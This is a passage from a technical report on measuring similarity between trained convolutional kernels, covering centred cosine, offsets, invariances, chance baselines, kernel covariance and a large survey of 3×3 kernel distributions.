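So the fit and the centred cosine are two forms of the same measure, and both ignore strength and offset. The fit also ignores sign, because it depends on ρ² and a negative *a* can reverse the candidate's sign. If *a* must be non-negative, the best fit for a candidate with negative ρ is *a* = 0, which gives a relative error of 1.

By this formula, a centred cosine of 0.95 leaves about 10% of the variation unexplained, 0.9 leaves 19%, and 0.7 leaves 51%. A fit can therefore miss half of the kernel's pattern even when the cosine seems high.

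Babaiee and colleagues first centre their candidates and scale them to length 1, which reduces the fit to *a* = *x*·*y* and *b* = *m*<sub>y</sub>. One matrix multiplication then gives the coefficients for every pair of candidate and trained kernel. For each trained kernel, they keep the candidate with the smallest error. By the formula above, this is always the candidate with the largest |ρ|, so in effect each of the eight master key filters also represents its negative.

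Each fitted kernel keeps its own *a* and *b* when it goes back into the network. ConvNeXt V2 Tiny has 6,624 depthwise kernels of size 7×7, or about 325,000 weights. The replacement has eight grids with 392 weights in total, plus 13,248 fitted coefficients. This is still a large reduction, but "eight filters" describes only the shapes and omits the two coefficients fitted for each kernel.

Babaiee and colleagues justify allowing *a* and *b* by saying that a linear shift preserves the heatmap, the coloured picture of the weights. This is true for positive *a* if the colour scale runs from the smallest weight to the largest. In the earlier survey, they trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses each kernel and then reconstructs it) with a centred cosine as its measure of error, so that linear changes would not count as error. Both choices assume that offset is irrelevant, so a finding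 that most kernels are linear shifts of a few shapes is not evidence for that assumption.

### The blur and spot kernels worked through

The dot product of the two kernels is 4×8 = 32 from the centre, minus 12 from the other eight positions, which makes 20. The squared weights of the blur kernel add up to 36 and those of the spot kernel to 72, so the raw cosine is

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{36}\,\sqrt{72}}=\frac{20}{6\times 8.49}=0.39$$

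The blur kernel's weights sum to 16, so its mean is 1.78. Subtracting the mean gives −0.78 in the corners, 0.22 along the sides and 2.22 in the centre. The spot kernel already sums to zero and doesn't change. The dot product is still 20, because subtracting a constant from one kernel makes no difference when the other sums to zero. What changes is the length of the blur kernel, which drops from 6 to 2.75:

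$$\frac{20}{2.75\times 8.49}=0.86$$

The rise from 0.39 to 0.86 therefore comes entirely from discarding the part of the blur kernel that passes brightness. That part makes up 79% of the kernel's squared length.

Now fit the blur kernel by the spot kernel. The coefficients are *a* = 20/72 = 0.28 and *b* = 1.78, and the fitted kernel is

```
blur            fitted             error
1  2  1         1.5  1.5  1.5      -0.5   0.5  -0.5
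2  4  2         1.5  4.0  1.5       0.5   0.0   0.5
1  2  1         1.5  1.5  1.5      -0.5   0.5  -0.5
```

The squared errors add up to 2, and the blur kernel's squared deviations from its mean add up to 7.56. The relative error is therefore 26%, which matches the formula's 1 − 0.86². Dividing by the sum of the kernel's squared weights, 36, would instead give under 6%, so a paper that reports relative error needs to state the denominator.

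On the uniform area of 10s, the fitted kernel gives 160, the same as the blur kernel. This output comes entirely from *b*. Without *b*, the fitted kernel is a weak copy of the spot kernel and gives 0. That copy does not account for 85% (1 − 0.39²) of the blur kernel's total squared weight.

Centring doesn't make the two operations agree on every image either. At a bright square of the chequerboard, the spot kernel gives 40 and the centred blur kernel gives −8.9, even though the cosine of 0.86 shows that their weights are similar overall.

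### Can a bias make up for the offset?

Lindeberg and colleagues treat a kernel's offset as inessential because, they argue, the bias that the network adds when it combines the depthwise kernels' outputs can compensate for it. Babaiee and colleagues argue similarly in the 2025 paper that the following pointwise layer can absorb *a*, and that *b* then "acts as a learnable bias".

The arithmetic doesn't support this as a general rule. Add *b* to every weight of a kernel *K* and apply the result to an image *X*:

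$$(K+b)*X=K*X+b\,L$$

Here *L* is the local sum, the total of all the pixels under the kernel at each position. A bias adds the same number everywhere, but *L* changes from place to place and from image to image. On the patch from the beginning, with three columns of 2s and a bright column of 8s, the numbers are:

| | Left position | Right position |
|---|---|---|
| Local sum | 18 | 36 |
| Output of V | 0 | 18 |
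| Output of V + 1 | 18 | 54 |
| Output of V + 1 with a bias of −18 | 0 | 36 |
| Output of V + 1 with a bias of −36 | −18 | 18 |

Each bias corrects one position and leaves the other wrong. No bias can be right for all images, because a brighter uniform image has a larger local sum while the bias stays the same. Batch normalisation has the same limit, since it subtracts the average of *bL* over a batch but not its variation. ConvNeXt's layer normalisation removes whatever all channels share at one location, but this would cancel the offsets only if *bL* were equal in every channel, and there is no general reason to expect that.

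How large the leftover is depends on the input, as a simple original model shows. Suppose every pixel under the kernel is the sum of a shared brightness level, which varies between locations with standard deviation *s*<sub>L</sub>, and independent detail with standard deviation *s*<sub>D</sub>. A centred kernel cancels the shared level, whereas the local sum adds it up *n* times. The two parts of the output then have standard deviations

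$$\lVert K\rVert\,s_D\qquad\text{and}\qquad |b|\sqrt{n^2s_L^2+n\,s_D^2}$$

If V has an offset of 0.1 and the shared level varies three times as much as the detail, V contributes 2.45 in units of *s*<sub>D</sub> and the offset contributes 2.72. More than half of the output's variation then comes from the offset, although the raw cosine between V and V + 0.1 is 0.99. With no shared level, the offset would contribute only 0.3. Offsets therefore matter most where neighbouring values are alike, as in photographs, and least where a channel has already lost its local brightness. Channels deep in a network could be of either kind.

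Centring makes little difference to edge detectors, because their weights already tend to sum to about zero. In the 2024 survey, Babaiee and colleagues plotted the sum of the weights for each type of kernel in ConvNeXt V2, and the sums for edge-like types are distributed around zero. Cross-shaped kernels have much larger sums. Types with a bright or dark spot in the middle also have sums away from zero, in opposite directions. Centring these kernels discards their sums, which help distinguish one type from another.

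Lindeberg and colleagues assigned each of the 6,624 kernels in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny to its closest idealised filter. They assigned 4,176 to Filter 8, a small Gaussian blur, and 915 to Filter 7, a sharpening kernel, which together make up 77% of the kernels. Both names imply a particular offset, because a Gaussian blur and a sharpening kernel leave a uniform image unchanged. But the published versions of Filters 7 and 8 turn a uniform image into zero.

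As Lindeberg and colleagues point out, this is a result of the centring used in the search for the eight filters. To model Filters 7 and 8, they had to add a constant back to each weight, about 0.012 for Filter 7 and 0.039 for Filter 8. They chose the constants that made each kernel as spatially compact as possible, then rescaled both kernels to give 1 on a uniform image of 1s. The trained kernels' own means would be a more direct guide to how much brightness the network passes on. The constant for Filter 8 is small beside its central weight of 0.92, but it adds up to 1.9 over 49 weights. In the model above, with *s*<sub>L</sub> equal to *s*<sub>D</sub>, it produces nearly twice as much variation in the output as the centred kernel does.

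Filters 7 and 8 are also very similar by this measure. Their centred cosine, calculated from the weights that Babaiee and colleagues publish, is about 0.91, mostly because a single central weight dominates both. The search repeatedly dropped the candidate whose removal reduced accuracy the least, yet it kept both filters, so a high centred cosine is not enough to make two kernels interchangeable.

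This doesn't undermine the replacement experiments. Lindeberg and colleagues, like Babaiee and colleagues, replace each kernel with *ax* + *b* and fit *b* separately for each one, so the network keeps its offsets. The experiments therefore don't test whether the offsets can be removed. Babaiee and colleagues also train new networks around frozen filters with a learnable *b*. Their wording could mean either that *b* is added to all of a kernel's weights or that it is an ordinary bias added to the kernel's output, which are different operations, as the equation above shows.

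Ignoring the offset is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know whether networks learn the same spatial pattern. For one who wants to know whether they learn the same operation, it can hide the main difference, and the remedy is to report it separately. Let *t*<sub>x</sub> = *n m*<sub>x</sub>²/‖*x*‖² be the share of a kernel's squared length that comes from its mean. Then the raw cosine is

$$\cos(x,y)=\rho\,\sqrt{(1-t_x)(1-t_y)}\;\pm\;\sqrt{t_x\,t_y}$$

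with a plus if the two means have the same sign and a minus if they have opposite signs. For the blur kernel *t* is 0.79, and for the spot kernel it is 0. The second term vanishes, and the first is 0.86 × √0.21 = 0.39.

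## Ignoring sign, flips, rotations and shifts, and the similarity expected by chance

The Sobel kernels, a pair of edge detectors from classical image processing, are V and H with the middle row or column doubled:

```
Sx                Sy
-1  0  1          -1 -2 -1
-2  0  2           0  0  0
-1  0  1           1  2  1
```

Sx and Sy, like V and H, have a cosine similarity of 0. Rotating Sx a quarter turn clockwise makes it identical to Sy and raises the similarity to 1. Counting the two as one type therefore requires trying the rotation before scoring, which also gives unrelated kernels more chances to look alike.

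### The best value over a set of transformations

Let *G* be the set of changes to ignore, including the option of changing nothing. The invariant similarity of two kernels is the highest cosine that any member of *G* can produce:

$$s_G(x,y)=\max_{g\in G}\ \cos\big(x,\,g(y)\big)$$

*G* usually includes sign changes (keep or negate), the eight symmetries of a square (four rotations in 90° steps, each with or without a flip) and shifts of a pixel or two. Whether the rest of the network can undo each change is a separate question, covered earlier.

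The table gives the similarity of four pairs of kernels. The spot kernel has 8 in the centre and −1 everywhere else, and the diagonal edge kernel has the rows (−2 −1 0), (−1 0 1) and (0 1 2).

| Pair | As they stand | Ignoring sign | Ignoring flips and quarter turns | Ignoring both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sx and Sy | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sx and −Sx | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spot and −spot | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
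| Sx and diagonal edge | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

As with V, negating Sx is the same as flipping it left to right, and flipping it top to bottom changes nothing. The sixteen combinations of sign and orientation therefore yield only four different kernels, and a measure that ignores flips also ignores the sign of an edge detector. Flips and quarter turns leave a centre-surround kernel such as the spot unchanged, so none of them can turn it into its negative. A survey that ignores orientation but not sign will therefore group dark-to-bright edges with bright-to-dark ones, but keep bright spots separate from dark spots.

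Shifts are harder to handle because they push weights off the grid and leave gaps that are filled with zeros. Moving Sx one pixel to the right removes half of its squared length. If the measure still divides by the original lengths, as it usually does, the lost weights limit how high the similarity can be. For the spot kernel and its negative, the best one-pixel shift raises the cosine from −1 to only 0.19.

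### Why other angles are unreliable

A quarter turn sends the grid position (*u*, *v*) to (−*v*, *u*), which is also on the grid. Castro, Pereira and Cardoso use only quarter turns for this reason in *Soft Rotation Equivariant Convolutional Neural Networks*. An eighth turn, which would line up Sx with the diagonal edge, sends most positions to points between the weights and some to points outside the grid, so the new weights have to be estimated by interpolation.

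Bilinear interpolation, a common choice, averages the four nearest weights according to their distance. One way to test it is to make two eighth turns in a row, which ought to equal one quarter turn. A quarter turn leaves the kernel below unchanged, but two interpolated eighth turns give this:

```
before            after two eighth turns
 1 -1  1           0.05 -0.26  0.05
-1  0 -1          -0.26  0.00 -0.26
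 1 -1  1           0.05 -0.26  0.05
```

The result has a cosine of 0.83 with the original and 19% of its length. The same test on Sx gives a kernel with a cosine of 0.999 with the exact quarter turn of Sx, though at half the length. Interpolation therefore preserves smooth kernels and damages those with fine detail, so a measure that relies on it favours smooth ones.

Taking the nearest weight instead of an average avoids the blurring, but small rotations then have no effect. On a 3×3 grid, any rotation of less than about 24 degrees leaves every weight in place. A 7×7 grid can represent more intermediate angles, although its corners still rotate off the grid.

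### Comparing features that do not change

A researcher can avoid searching for the best transformation by comparing quantities that the transformation doesn't change. For flips and quarter turns of a 3×3 kernel, the simplest are the centre weight, the average of the four side weights and the average of the four corner weights. But all three are 0 for Sx, for V and for the diagonal edge, so they cannot be used to distinguish one edge detector from another.

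For shifts, the natural quantity is a kernel's autocorrelation, which lists its dot product with a shifted copy of itself for every possible shift. Belmekki, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Map Similarity Reduction in Convolutional Neural Networks*, propose a measure that turns out to be of this kind. Write (*K*<sub>1</sub>⋆*K*<sub>2</sub>)[*n*] for the dot product of *K*<sub>1</sub> with *K*<sub>2</sub> shifted by *n*. Their "convolutional similarity" is the sum of the squares over all shifts. Multiplying out the squares and regrouping the terms (an original step) gives

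$$\sum_n (K_1\star K_2)[n]^2=\sum_n (K_1\star K_1)[n]\,(K_2\star K_2)[n]$$

The right-hand side is the dot product of the two autocorrelations. This measure ignores sign and half turns as well as shifts, because negating a kernel or rotating it by 180° leaves its autocorrelation unchanged, so it can't distinguish Sx from −Sx.

Belmekki and colleagues wanted to make a layer's output maps less alike, and their argument explains why a plain cosine of 0 can mislead. For an input *X* with enough padding, the dot product of the two output maps is

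$$\langle F_1,F_2\rangle=\sum_n (K_1\star K_2)[n]\,(X\star X)[n]$$

A cosine of 0 removes only the unshifted term, *n* = 0. Because the other terms remain, shifted copies of one kernel can have a cosine of 0 and still give nearly identical outputs on a photograph.

Belmekki and colleagues tested this on random one-dimensional kernels with three weights. Driving the kernels' dot product towards zero made the outputs less similar in 92% of runs with the Adam training algorithm and 68% with stochastic gradient descent. Driving their own measure towards zero made the outputs less similar in every run. Kernel cosine compares the weights at a fixed alignment, which suits a survey of shapes, but it is a poor indicator of whether two channels carry the same information.

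### How similar unrelated kernels are

Suppose the weights of two *k*×*k* kernels are drawn independently from a normal distribution, and both kernels are then centred. Centring removes one dimension, which leaves *d* = *k*² − 1 dimensions, or 8 for a 3×3 kernel and 48 for a 7×7 kernel. Each centred kernel is equally likely to point in any direction in the remaining space.

Fix one kernel as the north pole of a sphere in *d* dimensions. The cosine is then the height *t* of the other kernel on that sphere. The slice of the sphere at height *t* has radius √(1 − *t*²), so slices near the poles are small, and the more dimensions there are the faster they shrink. Allowing for the slope of the surface, the probability of a height near *t* is proportional to (1 − *t*²) raised to the power (*d* − 3)/2, and

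$$P(\cos>c)=\frac{\int_c^1 (1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}\,dt}{\int_{-1}^1 (1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}\,dt}$$

For *c* = 0.7, this is 1.8% with 3×3 kernels and about one in 10<sup>8</sup> with 7×7 kernels. The two differ so much because the power is 2.5 for 3×3 kernels and 22.5 for 7×7 kernels. If independent weights are a fair description of chance, the same cosine is weak evidence of a relation between two 3×3 kernels but very strong evidence between two 7×7 kernels.

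A search for the best match changes the odds. If *p* is the probability that one random candidate passes, the probability that at least one of *N* does is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

A random 3×3 kernel has a 1.8% chance of having a similarity above 0.7 with one other random kernel, but a 68% chance of having it with at least one kernel in a layer of 64 random kernels.

Ignoring more transformations adds to this, by an amount that depends on the symmetry of the kernel in question. If every distinct version of the kernel is at a right angle or more to the others, the chances very nearly add up, and this holds for both Sx and the spot kernel. The following are original calculations for random 3×3 candidates and a threshold of 0.7:

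| Ignored | Spot, one candidate | Spot, best of 64 | Sx, one candidate | Sx, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 68% | 1.8% | 68% |
| Sign | 3.6% | 90% | 3.6% | 90% |
| Flips and quarter turns | 1.8% | 68% | 7.2% | 99% |
| Both | 3.6% | 90% | 7.2% | 99% |

A kernel with no symmetry has eight distinct orientations, or sixteen versions if sign is also ignored. Its chance of matching a single random candidate can reach 14% with eight versions and 29% with sixteen, or somewhat less where versions are similar enough for their matches to overlap. The chance level therefore varies within a layer and is higher for asymmetric kernels than for symmetric ones, so a survey that applies one threshold to all of them will overstate how well the asymmetric ones recur.

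One-pixel shifts add less. For Sx, sideways and diagonal shifts discard so much of the kernel that the cosine cannot reach 0.7. Only vertical shifts contribute, and they raise the figure for one candidate from 1.8% to at most 3.4%. If the measure rescaled the kernel after each shift, sideways and diagonal shifts could also reach 0.7.

Keeping the chance of a false match among 64 candidates at 5% requires raising the threshold for 3×3 kernels from 0.7 to 0.88, or to about 0.95 for an asymmetric kernel when the measure ignores sign and orientation. 7×7 kernels with independent weights don't need a stricter threshold, because the chance of passing 0.7 is about one in 90,000 even with sixteen versions and 64 candidates.

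### Four earlier studies

Between 2016 and 2020, four groups looked for transformed copies of kernels or features inside single networks, mostly to build smaller or more accurate networks. They worked out much of what is needed to compare separately trained networks, and they differed in how they handled the similarity expected by chance.

*Opposite signs.* Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, noticed that the first-layer filters of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, seem to come in pairs of opposite sign. They scaled each filter φ<sub>i</sub> to length 1 and searched the layer for the filter most opposed to it:

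$$\bar\phi_i=\underset{\phi_j}{\arg\min}\ \langle\phi_i,\phi_j\rangle,\qquad \mu_i=\langle\phi_i,\bar\phi_i\rangle$$

A μ of −1 means the layer contains an exact negative of the filter. Shang and colleagues plotted μ for all five convolutional layers beside the values for random Gaussian filters. In the first layer, the trained values centre on a clearly negative value, while the random ones are only slightly below zero. The trained values move towards zero in deeper layers.

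The random result matches what geometry predicts. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each with 363 weights (11×11 in three colour channels). Among 96 random filters of that size, a filter's most negative cosine with the other 95 is typically about −0.13. However, trained first-layer filters are smooth stripes and blobs, and cosines between smooth filters are further from zero, in both directions, than cosines between random ones. Comparison with random filters alone therefore can't establish that the trained filters pair up.

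In a more convincing experiment, Shang and colleagues replaced ReLU with CReLU, which outputs both the positive part of a filter's response and the positive part of the negated response. One filter can then replace the pair V and −V. In a network trained on ImageNet with CReLU in its first four layers, the pairs disappeared and μ matched the random distribution. That network's architecture differed from AlexNet's, so the comparison is not perfectly controlled, but the result fits the explanation that ReLU networks learn opposite filters because ReLU discards negative responses.

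The accuracy results support this. On CIFAR-10, a CReLU network with half the filters and half the parameters of the original had an average error of 9.4%, compared with 10.2% for the original. On ImageNet, using CReLU in the first four layers reduced the error from 41.8% to 39.8%, and extending it to deeper layers, where pairs are rarer, did not reduce it further. A survey that ignores sign in the early layers of such networks would count pairs of filters as duplicates even though the network needs both.

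*Shifts.* Zhai, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Doubly Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how often filters in a layer are shifted copies of each other. Their *k*-translation correlation is the best cosine over all shifts of up to *k* pixels, leaving out the case of no shift:

$$\rho_k(W_i,W_j)=\max_{\substack{x,y\in\{-k,\dots,k\}\\(x,y)\neq(0,0)}}\frac{\langle W_i,\,T(W_j,x,y)\rangle}{\lVert W_i\rVert\,\lVert W_j\rVert}$$

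*T* shifts the filter by (*x*, *y*) and fills the gap with zeros. For each filter, they took the highest ρ<sub>1</sub> with any other filter in the layer, then averaged these values over the layer. Every convolutional layer of AlexNet and of VGG-19, a 19-layer network, scored well above a set of random Gaussian filters of the same shape. Lower layers generally scored higher.

A deep layer of VGG-19 has 512 filters, each with 3×3×512 = 4,608 weights. For random filters of that size, the highest similarity between one filter and the other 511, across eight shifts, is only about 0.04 (an original estimate). Almost any regularity in the trained weights would produce a higher similarity than this baseline.

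A smooth filter resembles its own one-pixel shift, so two smooth filters that are near-copies without any shift will also have a high ρ<sub>1</sub>, even though the formula leaves out the unshifted comparison. To isolate shifted copies, one could measure how much the best shift improves the similarity over no shift. Zhai and colleagues went on to build networks whose filters are cut from larger ones at different offsets, and these outperformed ordinary networks on three image collections. This suggests that shifted copies are useful, but it doesn't show how common they are in networks not designed to contain them.

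*Flips and quarter turns.* Of the four studies, only one compares single kernels, the unit that matters for claims about recurring shapes. Son, Nah and Lee (2018), in *Clustering Convolutional Kernels to Compress Deep Neural Networks*, wanted to store a network as a short list of shapes plus, for every kernel, an index and a scale. They used *k*-means clustering, which alternates between assigning each kernel to the nearest of *k* representative shapes and moving each shape to the average of its kernels. To allow for transformations, they minimised

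$$\sum_{n=1}^{k}\ \sum_{\hat w\in W_n}\lVert \hat w-\Phi_{t}(\mu_n)\rVert^2$$

over the shapes μ<sub>n</sub> and over the choice of flip or turn Φ<sub>t</sub> for every kernel *ŵ* in cluster *W*<sub>n</sub>.

They set each kernel's sign by a rule instead of trying both signs. They divided each kernel by its length and negated it if its centre weight was negative. The rule works for spots but not for edge detectors, whose centre weight is near zero. If noise makes the centre weight slightly positive in one copy of Sx and slightly negative in another, the rule turns the two copies into opposites. Taking the maximum similarity over both signs avoids this, and so does allowing flips.

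Son and colleagues applied the method to the 1.6 million 3×3 kernels of a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, then retrained the network with the shapes shared. The unmodified network had an error of 5.98%.

| Stored shapes | Orientations allowed for each | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 6.78% |
| 32 | 8 | 6.51% |
| 64 | 1 | 6.44% |
| 64 | 4 | 6.25% |
| 128 | 1 | 6.24% |
| 128 | 2 | 5.92% |
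| 256 | 1 | 6.23% |

Allowing orientations helps at every size. If the kernels came in families of eight, 32 shapes in eight orientations should do as well as 256 free shapes, but their performance is closer to that of 64 free shapes. The differences are small (0.3 percentage points is 30 of the 10,000 test images), so the ranking is only suggestive.

The study's lack of a random baseline is a serious gap for 3×3 kernels. A random uncentred 3×3 kernel has a better than even chance of a cosine above 0.83 with at least one of 256 random shapes or their negatives (another original calculation). A few hundred shapes cover nine-dimensional space fairly well regardless of what the network has learned. The retraining also lets the network adapt to shapes that fitted badly at the start.

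The uneven distribution of kernels across the shapes is better evidence of structure. In ResNet-18 with 256 shapes, the 16 most common shapes accounted for 19% of the kernels and the 16 least common for 2%. An even distribution would give each group about 6%. Son and colleagues noted that the most common shapes tended to be smooth.

*Rotated families of features.* *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes families of related features in InceptionV1, a network trained on ImageNet. They include ten curve detectors that look like rotated copies of one another, as well as families of edge and line detectors. Other families repeat a feature at several sizes or in several colours. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and left-right mirrored pairs become common, such as detectors for dogs' snouts facing left and right.

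They offer no similarity formula or random baseline. Instead, they test behaviour by rotating images that activate one curve detector and checking that the other detectors respond in turn. A chance resemblance between grids of weights would be unlikely to pass this test. However, the test applies to features built up over several layers, not to individual kernels. It also shows a limit of measures that allow only quarter turns. Ten evenly spaced copies of a detector would be 36 degrees apart, so such a measure would miss most of them.

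The connecting weights follow the same pattern. Olah and colleagues show circuits in which a set of weights rotates step by step from one detector to the next. Castro and colleagues give the rule for quarter turns when the inputs are themselves rotated copies of each other. A rotated copy of a filter in a deeper layer must turn each of the original kernels and also apply it to the rotated partner of its original input channel. Comparing kernels one by one detects the turn but does not account for the reassignment of channels, so it can find rotated kernels where there is no rotated filter.

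Which transformations to ignore may depend on the layer's depth. Castro and colleagues visualised VGG-19 and found that many channels in the fourth convolutional layer respond to the same feature at different angles. In the last layer, channels responded to a feature in a single orientation or equally in all orientations. Ignoring quarter turns therefore suits early layers best, while ignoring left-right flips may be more useful in the middle of a network. Researchers should choose which transformations to ignore before matching kernels, because trying several sets and keeping the one that gives the highest similarity further raises the similarity expected by chance.

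### Why smooth kernels need their own baseline

The random baselines in these studies make every weight independent of its neighbours, which is rarely true of trained kernels, especially large ones. In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) examined the depthwise kernels of ConvNeXt and of ConvMixer, a simpler network built from identical blocks. For each layer, they computed the covariance matrix Σ, whose entries measure how strongly each pair of weights in a kernel varies together. A 7×7 kernel has 49 weights, so its Σ is 49×49.

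Neighbouring weights in a kernel tend to rise and fall together, and weights near the centre vary more than those at the edge. Kernels are concentrated at the centre in early layers and more spread out in later ones. Two kernels that share these patterns will resemble each other even if they are otherwise unrelated.

The effect on the chance level can be large. Let λ<sub>i</sub> be the variance of a collection of kernels along its *i*-th principal component. The collection's effective dimension is

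$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The effective dimension *d*<sub>eff</sub> equals *d* if all *d* components have equal variance, and 1 if one component has all the variance. The average squared cosine between two unrelated kernels is roughly 1/*d*<sub>eff</sub>.

As an invented example, suppose weights one step apart have a correlation of 0.8, and each further step across or down multiplies the correlation by 0.8 again. After centring, the effective dimension drops from 8 to 4.1 for 3×3 kernels and from 48 to 9.4 for 7×7 kernels. Putting these values into the formula for random directions gives approximate chance levels for a cosine above 0.7:

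| Kernels | Effective dimension | One candidate | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3, independent weights | 8 | 1.8% | 68% |
| 3×3, smooth | 4.1 | about 9% | over 99% |
| 7×7, independent weights | 48 | one in 10<sup>8</sup> | one in 1.4 million |
| 7×7, smooth | 9.4 | about 1% | about 50% |

For the 7×7 kernels, smoothness makes a chance match about a million times more likely. The true chance of a match between smooth kernels is probably even higher, because the formula assumes their variation is spread evenly across directions, when much of it lies along just two, a left-to-right gradient and a top-to-bottom one. Two large kernels may therefore have a cosine of 0.7 only because both are smooth.

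A fairer baseline uses random kernels with the same mean and covariance as the trained ones. For each layer, the researcher fits a Gaussian distribution to the trained kernels, samples an equal number of artificial kernels from it, and applies the same centring, transformations and search to both sets. Each layer needs its own baseline because the covariance changes with depth. Only similarity above the layer's baseline indicates that particular shapes recur.

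Trockman and colleagues also give a recipe for a plausible covariance that needs no trained network. It starts from a bell-shaped bump *Z* of adjustable width and combines three tables made from it:

$$\Sigma=\tfrac12\big[M\odot(C-S)+S\odot C\big]$$

Here ⊙ multiplies the tables entry by entry. *C* makes nearby weights vary together, *M* gives central weights more variance, and *S* has the same central bump for every weight. The width grows with depth. The recipe works poorly for 3×3 kernels, which the researchers believe have a fundamentally different structure, so a baseline for these kernels should use the measured covariance.

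Trockman and colleagues did this work to give new networks better starting weights, and they also measured how much of a trained kernel's usefulness lies in its covariance. In one experiment, they froze the 9×9 depthwise kernels of a ConvMixer and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet for ten epochs, or passes through the data. The network classified 47.4% of images correctly with ordinary random kernels, 53.4% with random kernels that shared only a trained network's kernel statistics, and 54.4% with kernels copied from that trained network. Six of the seven points gained therefore came from the kernels' general texture rather than their individual shapes, though longer training might change that proportion.

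The covariance also carries over between networks. Covariances from a ConvMixer an eighth as wide gave 52.7% in the same test. On CIFAR-10, the best covariances for a network with 256 channels came from one with 32. Covariances from ImageNet networks also worked well for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

This complicates using covariance as a baseline. If separately trained networks arrive at similar covariances, that similarity is itself a kind of recurrence, and a covariance-matched baseline subtracts it. Such a baseline can help test whether individual shapes recur more than shared smoothness would produce, but testing whether networks share a distribution of kernels calls for comparing the distributions directly.

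## Surveys that compare distributions of kernel coefficients

The largest comparison of this kind is CNN Filter DB, a survey by Gavrikov and Keuper of 1,464,797,156 kernels, all 3×3, from 21,436 layers in 647 trained networks. They described each kernel by nine coefficients and compared the distributions of those coefficients across groups of networks, but did not compare kernels in pairs. They concluded that the distributions depend little on the training images or the task, and more on the architecture.

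### The collection

The networks perform 11 tasks, including classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel) and image generation. Their training data came from 71 datasets, which Gavrikov and Keuper sorted by hand into 16 visual categories, such as natural scenes, faces and seismic data. More than half of the networks (355) are ImageNet classifiers. Most of the networks came from public sources, but Gavrikov and Keuper trained many of those for small images themselves, choosing some that were far too large for their task.

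The survey compared groups by pooling all the kernels in each one, so networks with more kernels had more influence. In its model list, one network has 224 kernels and another has 46 million. At least thirteen of the networks come from two projects on adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it. These thirteen all classify CIFAR images, and they make up 2% of the networks but hold about 27% of the kernels (counted from the list for this report). Results for "classification" or "natural images" are therefore weighted heavily towards one unusual kind of network.

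The survey leaves out transposed convolutions, which enlarge their input, but it includes depthwise ones. Its MobileNetV2 for CIFAR-10 has 7,232 kernels, which equals the architecture's 7,136 depthwise kernels plus 96 from its regular first layer. Depthwise kernels are a tiny share of the survey's total because depthwise networks need so few.

### Computing the drift

After the largest-weight scaling described earlier, Gavrikov and Keuper subtract the average kernel *f̄* and compute the principal components *v*<sub>1</sub> to *v*<sub>9</sub>. The average kernel is nearly flat, with all nine weights between −0.045 and −0.035. A kernel's coefficient on component *i* is

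$$c_i=v_i\cdot(f-\bar f),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad f=\bar f+\sum_{i=1}^{9}c_i\,v_i$$

The nine coefficients reproduce the scaled kernel exactly, so the only information lost so far is the original kernel's strength. For each component *i* separately, they then divide the range between the smallest and largest coefficients into 70 equal bins and record the share of kernels in each bin. This gives a histogram *P*<sub>i</sub> for one group of kernels and *Q*<sub>i</sub> for the other.

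To compare two histograms, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the histograms are identical and grows when values common in *P* are rare in *Q*:

$$KL(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Swapping *P* and *Q* changes the result, so they add the two directions together. The sum simplifies to

$$KL_{\text{sym}}(P,Q)=\sum_x\big(P(x)-Q(x)\big)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

With two bins, comparing an even split with a 60–40 split gives 0.04, and comparing it with a 90–10 split gives 0.88.

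Gavrikov and Keuper replace any share below a small number ε with ε, because an empty bin would otherwise make the formula divide by zero. They don't give the value of ε in their methods section, though it affects the result. A bin that holds 1% of one group's kernels and none of the other's adds 0.09 to the divergence if ε is one in a million, but 0.23 if ε is one in a trillion.

The drift *D* is the sum of the nine divergences, each weighted by the share of variance *â*<sub>i</sub> that its component explains:

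$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{i=1}^{9}\hat a_i\,KL_{\text{sym}}(P_i,Q_i)$$

For the full collection, Gavrikov and Keuper give the shares as 0.40, 0.18, 0.12, 0.10, 0.07, 0.06, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.02. A difference along the first component therefore counts twenty times as much as an equal difference along the ninth.

The weighting matters because components with little variance can still differ a lot between networks. Across all pairs of networks, the average divergence was 0.90 on the first component, 0.78 on the sixth, 0.69 on the third and 0.58 on the second. These values are probably unweighted. If so, the sixth component contributes only about 0.05 to *D*, and the average *D* between two networks is between 0.6 and 0.75, for comparison with the smaller figures that follow.

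### Tasks, images, depth and families

*Tasks.* Networks for classification, segmentation, object detection and image generation have similar coefficient distributions, as expected, since networks for the other tasks usually contain a classification network as their main part. The discriminators of generative adversarial networks (GANs) are the clear outlier. In a GAN, a generator makes images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminators' coefficients follow almost the same bell curve on every component, and each component explains between 10% and 13% of the variance. Random weights would look much the same. Gavrikov and Keuper suggest that a successful generator leaves the discriminator "confused", unable to tell real images from fakes by the end of training. They didn't test this explanation, which could be done by examining discriminators from earlier in training.

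Kernel distributions differ little between most visual categories, and the researchers attribute most of the exceptions to the choice of networks. The collection has only one plant network, and its handwriting networks are all deliberately oversized. Networks trained on fractals, which are computer-generated patterns, are a more genuine exception. Their first component explains 53% of the variance, compared with 40% in the whole collection, yet they have fewer defective layers than average. Medical networks differ most, with sharp spikes in their distributions.

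Gavrikov and Keuper divided each network into ten equal parts by depth. The further apart two parts are, the more their kernels differ, and the last tenth differs most from the rest. They also compared the same part across different networks. Classifiers differ most from one another at both ends, segmentation networks in their deep layers, and object detectors mainly in the first tenth.

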